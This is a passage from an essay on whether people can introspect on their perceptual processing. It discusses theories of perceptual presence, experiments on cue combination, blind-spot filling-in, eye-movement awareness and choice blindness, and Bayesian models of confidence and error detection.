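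The patchwork is the closest thing in these examples to a visible intermediate stage. Yet the viewer experiences it as an odd picture, much as Livet would have predicted, and does not see the falling prior in it, if there is one. The explanation also fits the Necker cube less well, because either reading of the drawing explains all of its lines. In both effects, the viewer sees a series of results and has to infer that some process selects them.

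### Lucid dreams

A lucid dreamer knows during the dream that she is dreaming, and may be able to control it. If she can, she learns more about how her perceptions are produced than she would from an afterimage. If she decides that there should be a door in the wall and a door appears, she knows that her decision came first. But she decided only that there should be a door, and something else in her mind supplied the panels, the handle and the colour of the paint. She can observe her decision and its result without observing the processing in between.

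Her doubts about the dream also tend to be incomplete. Standing in the dream street, she may think "none of this is real" without doubting the body she seems to have there. Her brain produces that body just as it produces the street, while her actual body lies in bed. Metzinger's theory allows for this because transparency is a property of particular representations, so her representation of her surroundings can become opaque while her representation of herself stays transparent.

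Wiese mentions dreams in which people have no body and identify with a point in space that has no size. They still experience themselves as being somewhere, so losing the body does not by itself make the self seem like a representation. If lucidity came from observing the process that generates the dream, one might expect the self and the surroundings to start seeming like representations together, unless the brain produces them separately. A simpler explanation is that the dreamer has reached a correct conclusion about her surroundings but has not applied it to herself.

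Recognising that one is dreaming is also different from the dream looking unreal. *Exploring the link between synesthesia and lucid dreaming through perceptual presence* (Matsuda, 2026) used a questionnaire that measures the two separately. On a scale from 0 to 5, 616 Japanese students gave their dreams an average of 1.67 for insight that they were dreaming and 2.09 for realism. Their average for dissociation, a sense of detachment within the dream, was 1.05, the lowest of the eight subscales. The low dissociation score would fit a self that still seems real, but the averages do not separate lucid from ordinary dreamers, so they are weak evidence about what happens once a dreamer becomes lucid.

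### Derealisation

In derealisation, a person's waking surroundings seem unreal. Metzinger mentions that this can happen under severe stress and that the surroundings can seem more or less unreal over time. In depersonalisation disorder, a person's own body or emotions can seem unreal in the same way.

Derealisation is a useful case because things can lose their presence while little else about perception changes. Someone in this state can usually still recognise a parked car, judge its distance and walk round it. She has not begun to notice prior expectations or intermediate estimates. If her percept is opaque, it is so only in the sense that it does not seem to be the world itself.

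### What makes a perception seem real?

There are three competing explanations of why perceptions seem real. Seth offered synaesthesia as the test case for his. Synaesthesia is hard to reconcile with Metzinger's, because the colours seem unreal even though the earlier stages of processing that produce them are apparently hidden from introspection.

On Seth's explanation, the brain's model gives the probability of an input for each combination of a cause and a possible movement, rather than for each cause alone:

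p(input | cause, action)

Seth calls a model counterfactually rich if it covers many possible actions. The model of a tomato, for example, covers picking the tomato up and seeing it from the other side. The model of a synaesthetic colour covers fewer actions.

Tom Froese objected that Seth had explained why things seem to be objects rather than why they seem real. As Wiese presents the objection, a tomato seems both real and an object, whereas an afterimage seems neither and is more like an unstable shade of colour. Comparing the two therefore cannot show which property depends on richness. *Distinguishing volumetric content from perceptual presence within a predictive processing framework* draws a similar distinction between seeing something as having volume and experiencing it as present.

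Separating reality from objecthood requires something that seems real without seeming to be an object, such as a cloudless sky or the smell of the sea. Michael Madary had argued that smells seem present although a perceiver can do little to explore them. In *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, Seth first responds that richness may count only relative to what the brain expects, which would be very little for a sky. Seth also raises a problem about familiarity. A car's owner knows far more than a passer-by about how it would look from other angles, but it does not obviously look more real to her.

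In his later reply to Wiese, Seth gave up the idea of a single kind of presence. He now says that a tomato has a "world-revealing" presence, which goes with objecthood and which a blue sky lacks. He explains unreality separately, as arising when the brain fails to separate causes in the world from causes in the perceiver, a failure shown by violated predictions. Eye movements violate few predictions about a uniform sky, so the sky does not seem unreal.

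Hohwy instead proposes that things seem real to the extent that the generative model is deep, meaning that the brain explains its input by stable causes, such as a tomato that keeps its shape while it swings in the wind. Synaesthesia is harder to classify than it looks because part of the relevant model is deep. The letter that triggers a colour is an abstract item, the same in any typeface. Wiese concludes that the colour itself is still closely tied to the perceiver's perspective. If he is right, Hohwy's explanation correctly predicts that the colour seems unreal.

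The table compares how several things usually seem with what each explanation appears to predict.

| | Usual experience | Hidden stages | Richness alone | Depth | Violated predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real |
| Synaesthetic colour | Unreal | Real | Unreal | Unreal | Unreal |
| Afterimage | Unreal | Real | Unreal | Unreal | Unreal |
| Cloudless sky | Real | Real | Unreal | Unreal | Real |
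| Smell of the sea | Real | Real | Unreal | Unreal | Real |

Seth's later view matches every row, though he devised it with some of these cases in mind. Its prediction for synaesthetic colours is the least secure. If a synaesthete sees the colour on the letter itself, the colour stays on the page when her eyes move, as real ink would, so other predictions would have to fail for the view to hold. For instance, real red ink looks different under a green lamp. If the synaesthetic red does not, the brain would have evidence that it is not ink. An experimenter could check whether synaesthetic colours seem more real when a display makes them appear to respond to the lighting.

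Wiese gives two further counterexamples. The thought that one plus one equals two concerns something highly abstract, which stays the same from every perspective, but it does not seem present in the way a tomato does. This counts against Hohwy only if his explanation covers thoughts as well as perceptions, and Wiese doubts whether it makes sense to ask if thoughts have presence. In the second example, someone playing a racing game can do a great deal to change what she sees, but she experiences the cars as merely virtual. This objection to Seth is weaker than it first appears, because a virtual object probably still offers fewer possibilities than a real one, as Wiese admits in the case of a tomato. The player also has a real screen in front of her. What it depicts seems unreal, but her percept of the screen itself may be entirely transparent.

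He suggests instead that things seem real when the brain represents them as causally connected to their surroundings. A tomato rests on a plate and a hand could move it, whereas a synaesthetic colour doesn't interact with anything around it. But he sees a problem with this too. Someone with an obsessive fear of germs represents contamination as spreading from door handles to hands to other objects, yet the contamination probably still lacks the presence of a perceived thing.

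All of these explanations seem to have difficulty accounting for derealisation. The person can explore the car as fully as before, it is still a stable object among other objects, and she has gained no evident access to her processing. Defenders of each view could reply that something in her brain's model has changed without affecting her behaviour. They may be right, but they would need a measure of richness, depth or availability that does not rely on how real the car seems to her.

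### Direct evidence on the explanations

Experiments with a compass belt come closer to showing a change in a percept's status. The belt has vibrators that always signal magnetic north. Wiese reports a study by Kai Kaspar, Peter König and colleagues in which people wore it for several weeks. At first they mostly felt vibration on the skin. Later they began to experience information about location and direction, and the vibration receded into the background. The effects they reported had weakened two months after they stopped wearing the belt.

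On Metzinger's view, the vibration is an earlier stage that became harder to notice, leaving the sense of direction. But the wearers were also learning how the signal changed as they turned, which Seth's explanation emphasises, so the result fits both views. It also suggests that practice can make a stage hard to notice even if people once noticed it easily. A new wearer who deliberately works out where north is can probably describe how she did it better than an experienced wearer.

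Matsuda's survey addresses synaesthesia more directly, but she starts from the opposite assumption to Seth's. She treats a synaesthetic colour as an addition to ordinary perception, which increases the number of possible sensory changes and so should make an experience more present. She therefore expected synaesthetes to have more lucid dreams, especially ones they could control. Students who saw colours or shapes in response to music, pain or emotions, or who saw numbers and dates laid out in space, did score higher for dream control. Those who saw letters in colour showed no such general benefit.

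This result does little to support her view of presence. The students reported their own synaesthesia, and 68 per cent claimed at least one of the four kinds, which suggests a loose standard, even though some kinds are more common than others. The survey measured neither counterfactual richness nor how real the synaesthetic sensations seemed. Vivid imagery could explain both the synaesthesia and the control over dreams.

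*Sensorimotor predictions shape reported conscious visual experience* describes an experiment on how predictions about action affect vision. Flashing patterns shown to one eye temporarily kept an image shown to the other eye out of awareness. Tasks like this measure when an image becomes visible. But an image can be fully visible and still seem unreal, as synaesthetic colours do, so an effect on visibility would not settle the dispute about presence.

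Other critics reject the assumptions behind the dispute. In *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, Di Paolo (2014) urges Seth to shift the emphasis from the brain to the world. In *Perceptual presence enacted*, Myin, Zahidi and Degenaar argue that an account of presence or synaesthesia need not assume representations. If perceiving a car involves no representation of it, then the car can seem real without a hidden representation, and there is no construction that anyone could learn to notice. But these critics still have to explain why some perceptions come to seem like products of the mind.

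*How does the brain encode epistemic reliability?* (2014), a reply to Seth, proposes that how real a percept feels depends on both its richness and whether the stages of its processing are hidden from introspection. This may well improve the account of felt reality, but it makes felt reality a worse guide to introspective access. A percept could then seem unreal just because it lacks richness, even if every stage of its processing is still hidden.

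### Would a threshold give access to the process?

A brain also has to tell what it perceives from what it imagines. Seth notes that the two are closely related in predictive theories, because running the generative model of an absent object amounts to imagining it. The brain therefore needs some way to check where its signals came from. Hakwan Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring holds that consciousness itself involves a mechanism that monitors the reliability of the brain's sensory signals.

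The simplest such mechanism would use a threshold. Suppose that the visual activity representing a car can range from 0 to 10. Seeing a car in daylight produces about 7, imagining one produces about 3, and anything above 5 seems real. This works most of the time, but it makes predictable mistakes. An unusually vivid daydream that reaches 6 will seem real. A car in fog that produces only 3 will not seem real, unless the person is also imagining a car, in which case the two signals might add up to 6.

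A more elaborate mechanism could subtract what the person is deliberately imagining. In the last example, it would subtract 3 from 6, leaving 3, the contribution of the foggy car. Experimenters can distinguish the two mechanisms by asking people to imagine a striped pattern while a faint real one fades in on a screen. If the brain applies a threshold to the total, people should report a real pattern more often when it matches the one they are imagining. If the brain subtracts accurately, whether the patterns match should make no difference.

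A threshold gives the person very little access to the process. She learns only whether the signal was above 5. Even if she could also sense its strength, she couldn't tell whether a total of 6 came entirely from the world, entirely from imagination or equally from both. The agent with an estimate of 14 metres faced the same problem. A threshold, like the rule Singh and colleagues imagined, depends on the process without representing it.

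Subtraction would require more, because the mechanism would need a separate estimate of what the person's own mind had contributed. That estimate is information about the inference rather than its result, but the person would not have to experience it. If Lau is right, every conscious perceiver monitors her sensory signals, yet ordinary perceivers just see cars. The monitoring may make the cars seem real while remaining as hidden from the perceiver as the processing it monitors.

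### Meditation

Training in meditation might make perceptions opaque. In one form of mindfulness practice, people watch their thoughts come and go without judging or choosing among them. Metzinger thinks contemplative traditions have gone further and shown that people can attend to an experience as an experience. He uses this against the philosopher Frank Hofmann, who holds that when people try to point mentally to an experience, they pick out its content rather than the experience itself.

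If Metzinger is right, Harman's prediction about the tree is false for trained observers, which would be important for the debate about transparency. But a meditator who becomes aware of seeing the car has noticed something like Moore's awareness of blue, which is very different from observing an inference.

Some experienced meditators report "pure awareness", a state that seems to contain consciousness and hardly anything else. *Minimal phenomenal experience* (2020) proposes that pure awareness is itself the content of a predictive model, which represents tonic alertness, the brain's sustained level of wakefulness. If so, meditators in this state are still perceiving through models, mainly a very simple one, rather than observing the process behind their ordinary perceptions. The content of that simple model might be accurate, since they really are alert, but they would learn nothing from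 it about how they come to see a car.

Meditators' reports may also reflect their expectations, since many have learned from teachers or books that the mind constructs what it perceives. Nisbett and Wilson's participants similarly explained their judgments by common theories. To show that training improves self-knowledge, researchers would have to compare what meditators say about their processing with an independent measure of it, before and after the training. They could, for example, give the switching test, in which the weights change but the percept does not, to trained observers and to beginners who had learned the same theory.

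If things seem less real to a person after training, that alone does not show that she has learned how her visual system works. Things also seem less real in derealisation, and hardly anyone would take that as evidence that the person had learned this.

### Psychedelics

Psychedelic drugs raise the same issue more dramatically, because they can change perception so much that people conclude that ordinary perception must be a construction too. That conclusion may be true, but a feeling of discovery can accompany a mistake as easily as a real discovery. Metzinger and Jennifer Windt use the term "E-fallacy" for the mistake of treating a state as knowledge because it feels like knowing.

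Suppose, purely for illustration, that a drug makes the agent at dusk rely less on its expectations. Its prior mean is still 10 metres, but the variance rises from 4 to 10. The measurement is again 16 metres with a variance of 2. The new posterior is:

posterior precision = 1/10 + 1/2 = 0.6

posterior mean = (0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 16) / 0.6 = 15

The car now looks a metre further away than before, and the agent is slightly less sure of the distance. Its perception has changed because a parameter of its inference has changed. But the agent cannot tell from the number 15 which one, and a slightly different measurement could have led to the same percept without any drug.

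The agent could still work out its prior mean, which neither percept gives on its own, by comparing the two percepts, provided that only the precision of the prior has changed. Multiplying each percept's mean by its precision gives 10.5 for the sober percept and 9 for the drugged one, a difference of 1.5. The precisions differ by 0.15, and dividing 1.5 by 0.15 gives a prior mean of 10 metres.

This shows how an altered state could lead to accurate knowledge of one's own processing. But the agent has to remember its sober percept exactly, and know that the measurement was the same both times and that the drug affected only the prior. If it wrongly believed the drug had affected its eyes instead, the same division would lead it to conclude that its measurement had been 10 metres. Even when its assumptions are right, it calculates its prior from its estimates, as the agent with the tape measure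 did, rather than observing it.

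## What can people report about their own perceptual processing?

Some experiments test introspective access more directly than feelings of unreality can, by using tasks meant to require information about the processing behind a percept. Researchers rarely ask participants to introspect in these experiments. But if people cannot use a piece of information in any task, they presumably cannot introspect on it either, so failure is evidence against introspective access. Success is harder to interpret, because people often have another way of finding the answer.

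### Cues that the brain has already combined

The visual system can use several cues to judge how much a surface slants away from the viewer. One is texture, since a regular pattern looks finer and more squashed as the surface recedes, and another is binocular disparity, the slight difference between the two eyes' images. Averaging such cues makes the estimate more precise. In the preregistered study *Learning new perceptual skills*, for example, people's depth estimates were less noisy with both size and disparity than with the better of the two alone. But it may not be possible to recover the individual values from their average. In *Combining sensory information*, Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002) asked whether people can still use a single cue after their brain has combined it with another.

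The test depends on making the cues conflict. Suppose texture and disparity each indicate slant with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the brain gives them equal weight. Their average then has a standard deviation of about 3.5 degrees. If both cues indicate that one surface is 10 degrees steeper than another, the averages also differ by 10 degrees, and the difference is easier to see than it would be with one cue. If instead texture indicates that the surface is 10 degrees steeper and disparity indicates that it is 10 degrees shallower, the two averages are the same. Someone who can still consult the texture by itself will notice the difference in texture as easily as if it were the only cue, while someone who has only the average won't notice it.

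Hillis and colleagues asked participants to pick out the one stimulus of three that differed from the other two. In one version, participants judged slant from texture and disparity, and in the other they judged the size of an object they could both see and feel. People lost access to the individual cues within vision but kept it across vision and touch. *Multisensory Oddity Detection as Bayesian Inference* compares the results of two participants with several models. When the visual cues conflicted, the participants did worse than they would have by using one cue and ignoring the other. They did not keep vision and touch perfectly separate either, and did worse in that version than a person could by making full use of both the combined estimate and the single ones.

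These participants had the first of the four grades of access (content, reliability, parameters and steps), since they perceived a slant. They lacked the intermediate values they would have needed to report the steps. They also could not have worked out the weights by comparing the estimate with its inputs because, as with the car at dusk, different weights could have led to the same estimate.

When people both see and touch an object, they keep two percepts, a seen size and a felt size. This is still access to content and doesn't show that they know how their brain combined the two. If someone saw an object as 50 millimetres wide, felt it as 56 and judged it to be 52, she could calculate that touch had a weight of one third. But she would have to hold all three values in mind, and she would only be inferring the weight, like the agent with the tape measure.

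This difference between the senses makes sense. Texture and disparity at the same point in the visual field nearly always come from the same surface, so a discrepancy between them is usually error, and averaging them does little harm. The eye and hand, however, are often on different objects. Someone may look at a cup while feeling for a key in her pocket, and a brain that automatically averaged the two signals would misperceive both objects. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) found that the mechanism combining vision and touch is specialised for signals from the same place. To decide whether two signals belong together, the brain has to keep them separate at least until it has compared them.

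If this explanation is right, whether people lose access to single cues depends on how dependably the cues have gone together, and the boundary between the senses matters only because cues within a sense usually go together more dependably. *Newly learned shape–color associations show signatures of reliability-weighted averaging without forced fusion* gives some support for this. People in its experiment learned to use an object's shape as a cue to its colour. They came to average this cue with the colour they saw, giving more weight to the more reliable cue, but they did not lose access to the single cues, even though both were visual. *Flexible integration of visual cues in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder* reports that children under 12 do not yet benefit from having texture and disparity together. If they are not averaging the cues, they should still be able to use each one separately.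 Adults may have lost this ability, though it would rarely have been useful outside a laboratory.

*V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* argues that people merely interpret these cues together, without the brain combining them in perception, and that highly artificial displays lead people to judge that the cues have fused. The loss would then occur in judgment rather than perception. But participants were trying to find the odd stimulus, so they had good reason to use a separate cue if they could. If both cues remain in experience, we need an explanation for why participants did not do this.

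### What people see in the blind spot

Each eye has a region without light receptors, where the optic nerve leaves the retina. People don't notice a hole there, even with one eye closed, because the visual system fills it in from the surroundings. The filled-in part of a percept is clearly inferred, since the eye detects no light from that part of the scene. Someone who knew how reliable her percepts were should trust the filled-in part less than the rest.

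Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017), in *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, tested this with glasses that could show an image to one eye at a time. Participants saw two striped patches, one on each side, and had to choose the one with continuous stripes. Sometimes a patch had a small inset in the middle with stripes at right angles. Participants chose the continuous patch 98.8 per cent of the time when the inset was visible, but when it fell inside the blind spot, they saw continuous stripes in its place.

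In the important trials, both patches looked continuous, but one lay partly in the blind spot. Only that patch could hide an inset, so the other was the safe choice. Ehinger and colleagues expected people to make the safe choice or choose at random, but people favoured the filled-in patch.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Patch they favoured | Preference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
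| 1 | 24 | Find the continuous patch | Filled-in | 15.0% (8.5–21.1) |
| 2 | 27 | Find the continuous patch | Filled-in | 12.5% (7.4–17.5) |
| 3 | 24 | Find the continuous patch | Filled-in | 13.2% (6.5–19.6) |
| 4 | 25 | Find the patch with an inset | Fully visible | 7.7% (1.6–13.7) |
| 5 | 24 | Find the continuous patch | Filled-in | 14.5% (7.6–21.1) |

The later experiments tested other explanations. People might simply prefer the outer side of each eye's field of view, where the blind spot lies and vision is somewhat better. Experiments 2 and 3 therefore also placed patches above the blind spot and to either side of it, and the preference there was only 3 to 7 per cent. Experiment 4 reversed the task, and the preference reversed too, which rules out a general liking for whatever appears in the blind spot. Participants might also have learned to bet on the blind spot because they never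 saw an inset there. In Experiment 5, they never saw an inset in the outer location above the blind spot either, but they showed no clear preference for that location.

The researchers excluded 56 of 175 recruits for failing a screening test, in which some reported insets that lay in their blind spot. Most of those excluded were probably inattentive rather than unusually perceptive, since 80 per cent of them also reported at least one inset in a patch that had none.

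People here misjudged reliability, the second grade. Yet some information about the percept's origin must have reached the decision, because they favoured one of two patches that looked the same. They used that information in the wrong direction, favouring the less reliable patch. Ehinger and colleagues speculate that filled-in content produces little prediction error because no input contradicts it, and that later stages of processing treat a small error as a sign of quality. An agent that judged its percepts this way would overrate any estimate that its data could not contradict.

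The preference does not seem to be limited to the blind spot. In dim light people rely on receptors called rods, and the centre of the retina has none, so the visual system has to fill in the centre of vision. *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision* reports that people are overconfident about what they see there as well. However, *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* reports that people have little confidence in how they complete an object partly hidden behind another. This is probably because they can see the object in front, as any bystander could, so their low confidence need not come from introspection.

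### Where people think they looked

Eye movements supply the data for visual inference, and in active inference, choosing where to look is part of the same process as perceiving. People make tens of thousands of these movements a day, and each one changes the image on the whole retina. One would therefore expect eye movements to be the easiest part of the process to report.

In an earlier experiment by Tom Foulsham and Alan Kingstone, people could tell their own gaze patterns from someone else's 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Clarke, Mahon and colleagues (2017) suspected that even this small success did not come from remembering eye movements, and tested this in the three experiments reported in *People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements*.

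In the first, 32 people searched 28 crowded scenes from the *Where's Wally?* books. They then saw each scene again with two gaze paths drawn on it, their own and the previous participant's. When both people had searched for the same object, participants could not tell which path was theirs. When the other person had searched for something else, participants chose correctly in 64 to 77 per cent of cases, depending on the instructions. They may have remembered what they had searched for and chosen the path that led to it, although paths with different targets also tended to look less alike.

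In the second, another 32 people viewed a photograph for three seconds and named about five objects in it. They then said whether they had looked directly at a particular object. Clarke and colleagues estimated how often people would say yes in each case:

| | Had not looked at it | Had looked at it |
|---|---|---|
| Had not named it | 14% | 33% |
| Had named it | 63% | Higher still |

So remembering an object affected the answers more than looking at it did. The obvious explanation is that people reasoned "I remember it, so I must have looked at it". That inference is usually sensible, but an outsider with a list of the objects they had named could make it too. Clarke and colleagues calculated how accurate such an outsider would be if they said yes to the named objects and no to the others. The typical participant was only 3.8 percentage points more accurate, and about a quarter of participants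 were less accurate. A claim of privileged access requires people to do better than an informed observer, and this comparison is close to a test of that. Still, the rise from 14 to 33 per cent for objects people had not named suggests that looking leaves a faint trace.

The third experiment removed most opportunities for such reasoning. Twenty-eight people moved their eyes to a single cross. On half of the trials, the cross jumped while their eyes were moving, so they had to correct the movement. Half a second later, they watched a replay of either their own eye movement or someone else's. They could not tell which, even when their own movement had included a large correction. But they tended to claim accurate movements as their own, as we would expect if they were relying on an idea of how their eyes normally behave.

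Other studies have found somewhat more awareness. In *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness*, Mahon, Clarke and Hunt (2018) made an irrelevant object appear suddenly, which often draws the eyes to it. Participants reported about a quarter of the times they mistakenly looked at the object, and were more likely to report it if their eyes had rested there for longer. The amount of attention the object received, as the researchers measured it, made no difference. In *In pursuit of saccade awareness*, people had some control over the quick jumps their eyes made to catch up with a moving target, but were rarely aware of them, so people can influence a process without being able to observe it. Participants in all of these tasks gave explicit reports, however, and Chua and Kosovicheva (2024) point out in *Follow the Dot* that such reports might miss implicit awareness.

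The fourth grade is missing here. The participants knew what was in the scenes but could rarely say which eye movements had given them that information. An eye movement is a bodily event and not a step in an inference, but this hardly helps the case for introspection, because steps entirely inside the brain have no visible counterpart that people could have learned to recognise.

### Why people think they chose something

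The most famous evidence against introspection concerns choices rather than percepts. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

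The shoppers may have been right to deny that position affected their choice. A commentary published with Newell and Shanks (2014), *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argues that position was correlated with the choice without necessarily causing it. Shoppers may have gone along the row from left to right, following the rule of switching to the next pair if it was as good as the last. They would then end up on the right without preferring that side. A fair test of awareness would have to ask about this rule. But a shopper who had noticed herself following it would probably have mentioned the order in which she compared the stockings. The objection therefore shows that Nisbett and Wilson may have named the wrong cause, but not that the shoppers knew the right one.

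In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials they used a card trick to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at once and about a quarter by the end of the experiment. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts that some participants gave reasons that were true only of the face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) repeated the experiment with 80 people, who noticed the swaps at nearly the same rate.

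A participant who misses a swap has lost track of content: which face she chose. Her explanation of the choice is what bears on introspection. Explanations for swapped and unswapped faces did not differ in certainty, detail or emotion, which led Johansson and colleagues to suspect that people make up their reasons even when nobody has tricked them. That inference is less secure than the finding, because two explanations can sound alike even if one draws on memory and the other on the photograph in the speaker's hand.

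People in choice-blindness experiments may also notice more swaps than they mention. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped 8 of their 30 choices. Participants mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When they later saw a sheet showing all the pairs, they correctly picked out 84 per cent of the swapped ones, including 83 per cent of those they had not mentioned, with an average of less than one false alarm each. Many explained that they had assumed they had pressed the wrong key, or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Their pupils also widened more after a swap, whether or not they mentioned it.

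Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are much less blind to their choices than the earlier work suggested. Their evidence is convincing for colour photographs, but less so for black-and-white faces like those in the original experiments, which they showed to another 23 people. These participants picked out only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned, and wrongly picked out 9 per cent of the other pairs. Their pupils widened even for swaps they never identified, but this shows only that something in the brain registered a mismatch, not that the participants knew about it. The study also swapped the faces by computer rather than by card trick, and people may find it easier to blame a computer than a person for a mistake. Poor memory for faces surely contributes to choice blindness, though *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that it cannot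 be the whole cause.

### Guided interviews

Perhaps people do badly in these experiments because nobody has helped them to introspect. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 students and followed one of each student's three swapped choices with an elicitation interview. The interviewer handed over the photograph face down and asked the student to return mentally to the moment of choosing, hear the question again and see the two faces as they had looked then. She asked what had happened first, what came next and how the student had compared the faces, but avoided asking why the student had chosen one. The student turned the photograph over only after 17 to 45 minutes.

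Students detected 80 per cent of the swaps after an interview and 33 per cent without one, even though the interview made them wait much longer, which should have weakened their memory. They could not have prepared for it, since they did not know in advance which choices the interviewer would ask about. Students must often have remembered enough to detect a swap, even when the ordinary question "why did you choose this one?" did not bring it to mind. The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped, but Petitmengin and colleagues reply that she never suggested what a face looked like and that others can check this in the recordings.

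They also draw the stronger conclusion that the interviews gave reliable access to the process of choosing. The students did describe it in detail. Some said they had gone back and forth between the faces as in a game of spot the difference. Others said they had laid one remembered face over the other like tracing paper, or had imagined saying hello to each woman and waited to see how it felt.

But detecting the swap does not show that students' accounts of how they chose are accurate. A student who remembers that the woman she chose had dark hair and large eyes will notice when she turns over a photograph of someone else, even if her whole account of how she chose is invented. The researchers themselves attribute the better detection to the repeated instructions to recall the pictures, and the richer descriptions to the large number of questions. Better detection is evidence of better memory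 for the pictures. They argue that the descriptions of the choice process drew on the same reliable memory of the moment of choice. That is possible, but someone can remember a face well without remembering equally well how she compared it with another.

They also report that the students who missed the swap after an interview had all chosen by how the faces made them feel, whereas most of those who detected it had compared features. We would expect this too if detection depended on remembering what the faces looked like. The classification is based on the students' own descriptions, so it cannot show that those descriptions are accurate.

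An experiment could separate the two kinds of access by having one group only recall the pictures and another only describe how they chose. If recall alone raised detection to 80 per cent, questions about the process would have added nothing to detection. The descriptions would need a separate test. Some students said which face they had looked at first, or that their gaze had gone clockwise round it, and Petitmengin and colleagues suggest checking such claims with an eye tracker. Clarke and colleagues' results give little reason to expect the claims to be accurate, but their participants had no interviewer to help them.

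In *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013) concede that individual reports may be flawed if taken as complete and objective accounts of cognitive processes. They think defenders and critics of introspection expect different things of it. This is a reasonable defence of using interviews to study experience, but an observer of perceptual inference would need much of the completeness and objectivity that it gives up.

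### From choices to percepts

Even if eye tracking confirmed everything the students said, that would not show that people can report how they perceive. The students took about three seconds to choose, and much of what they did in that time was conscious. They looked at one face, then at the other, and sometimes formed a mental image. Meanwhile, their visual systems turned patches of grey into faces. In the examples that Petitmengin and colleagues give, the students begin their accounts with faces they already saw and say nothing about that process.

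The failures do not apply directly to perception either. A person who misses a swap may have forgotten a face or been too polite to complain, but neither explains why people cannot separate texture from disparity in a surface they are still looking at. The experiments on cues and the blind spot are better evidence about perception because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to contradict an experimenter.

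The way people fill gaps in their self-knowledge does carry over. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), an essay for the National Humanities Center, the philosopher Peter Carruthers says that people always learn about their own thoughts by interpretation, much as they learn about the thoughts of others. The only difference, he says, is that they have some extra sensory evidence about themselves, such as their inner speech and visual imagery. This fits the participants who remembered an object and inferred that they had looked at it. If Carruthers is right, people have less evidence for explaining their percepts than their choices. Someone explaining a choice can draw on what she saw and imagined while making it, but when she tries to explain how she came to see a face, she usually has no percept earlier than the face itself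 to draw on.

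## Can a second inference assess the first?

People who cannot say how they reached a perception can often tell that they got something wrong. Someone who presses the wrong key in a fast visual task may know it immediately, without being told. She could know this without having observed her perceptual inference, if she made a second inference that used whatever evidence she had left to estimate whether the first had led her to the right answer.

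Researchers usually study such self-assessment by asking people how confident they are in a decision. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, define confidence as the probability that a choice was correct, given the person's internal states and her beliefs about how noisy those states are. They compare three ways a brain could compute confidence.

### Three sources of confidence

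Suppose a car at dusk is moving either left or right, and both directions are equally likely beforehand. The agent's brain receives a noisy signal that averages −1 if the car is moving left and +1 if it is moving right, with a standard deviation of 1. The agent chooses "right" if the signal is above zero and "left" otherwise.

In a first-order architecture, the agent reads its confidence from the same signal that determined its choice. A signal of +1 leads it to choose "right" with a confidence of 0.88, and a signal of +0.1 leads to the same choice with a confidence of 0.55. Its confidence cannot fall below 0.5, because a signal that favoured "left" would have made it choose "left", so it can never think that it has probably made a mistake.

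In a postdecisional architecture, evidence continues to arrive after the choice. If the first signal is −0.3, the agent chooses "left" with a confidence of 0.65. If a second sample of +1.3 then brings the total to +1, the probability that the car is moving left drops to 0.12. The agent discovers its mistake only by learning more about the car.

In a second-order architecture, one signal determines the choice and a separate but correlated signal informs the agent's confidence. Fleming and Daw leave open where the correlation comes from. The two signals might travel along parallel pathways, or the confidence signal might be a noisy copy of the decision signal. Either way, the agent no longer has the decision signal when it assesses its choice, so it has to infer what that signal probably was. Its confidence is

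z = P(d = a | X_conf, a, Σ)

where d is the car's actual direction, a is the direction the agent chose, X_conf is the confidence signal, and Σ stands for the agent's beliefs about how noisy the two signals are and how closely they correlate. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each direction:

P(d | X_conf, a, Σ) ∝ P(d | X_conf, Σ) × P(a | X_conf, d, Σ)

The first factor is what the confidence signal indicates about the car. The second is how likely the agent would have been to make this choice if the car had been moving in direction d. The agent calculates this likelihood by adding up the probabilities of all the decision signal values that would have led to the choice.

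The other two architectures are special cases of this one. If the two signals are identical, this architecture reduces to the first-order one. If the confidence signal contains everything the decision signal contained about the car, as it does when evidence accumulates without loss, the result is the postdecisional architecture, and the agent learns nothing new from its choice.

### How an agent can detect its own error

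Suppose both signals have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.6. The agent has chosen "left", but its confidence signal is +1.

| Direction of the car | Probability from the confidence signal | Probability of choosing "left" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.119 | 0.401 | 0.048 |
| Right | 0.881 | 0.106 | 0.093 |

The agent's confidence in "left" is 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.093), or 0.34. Since this is below 0.5, the agent concludes that it probably made a mistake. If it had chosen "right" and received the same confidence signal, its confidence would have been 0.92.

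The agent treats its own choice as evidence. The confidence signal alone gives "left" a probability of 0.12, but the agent would rarely have chosen "left" if the car had been moving right, so the choice raises the probability to 0.34. The agent could use the same calculation to assess another person's choice, and Fleming and Daw introduce their formula with that case.

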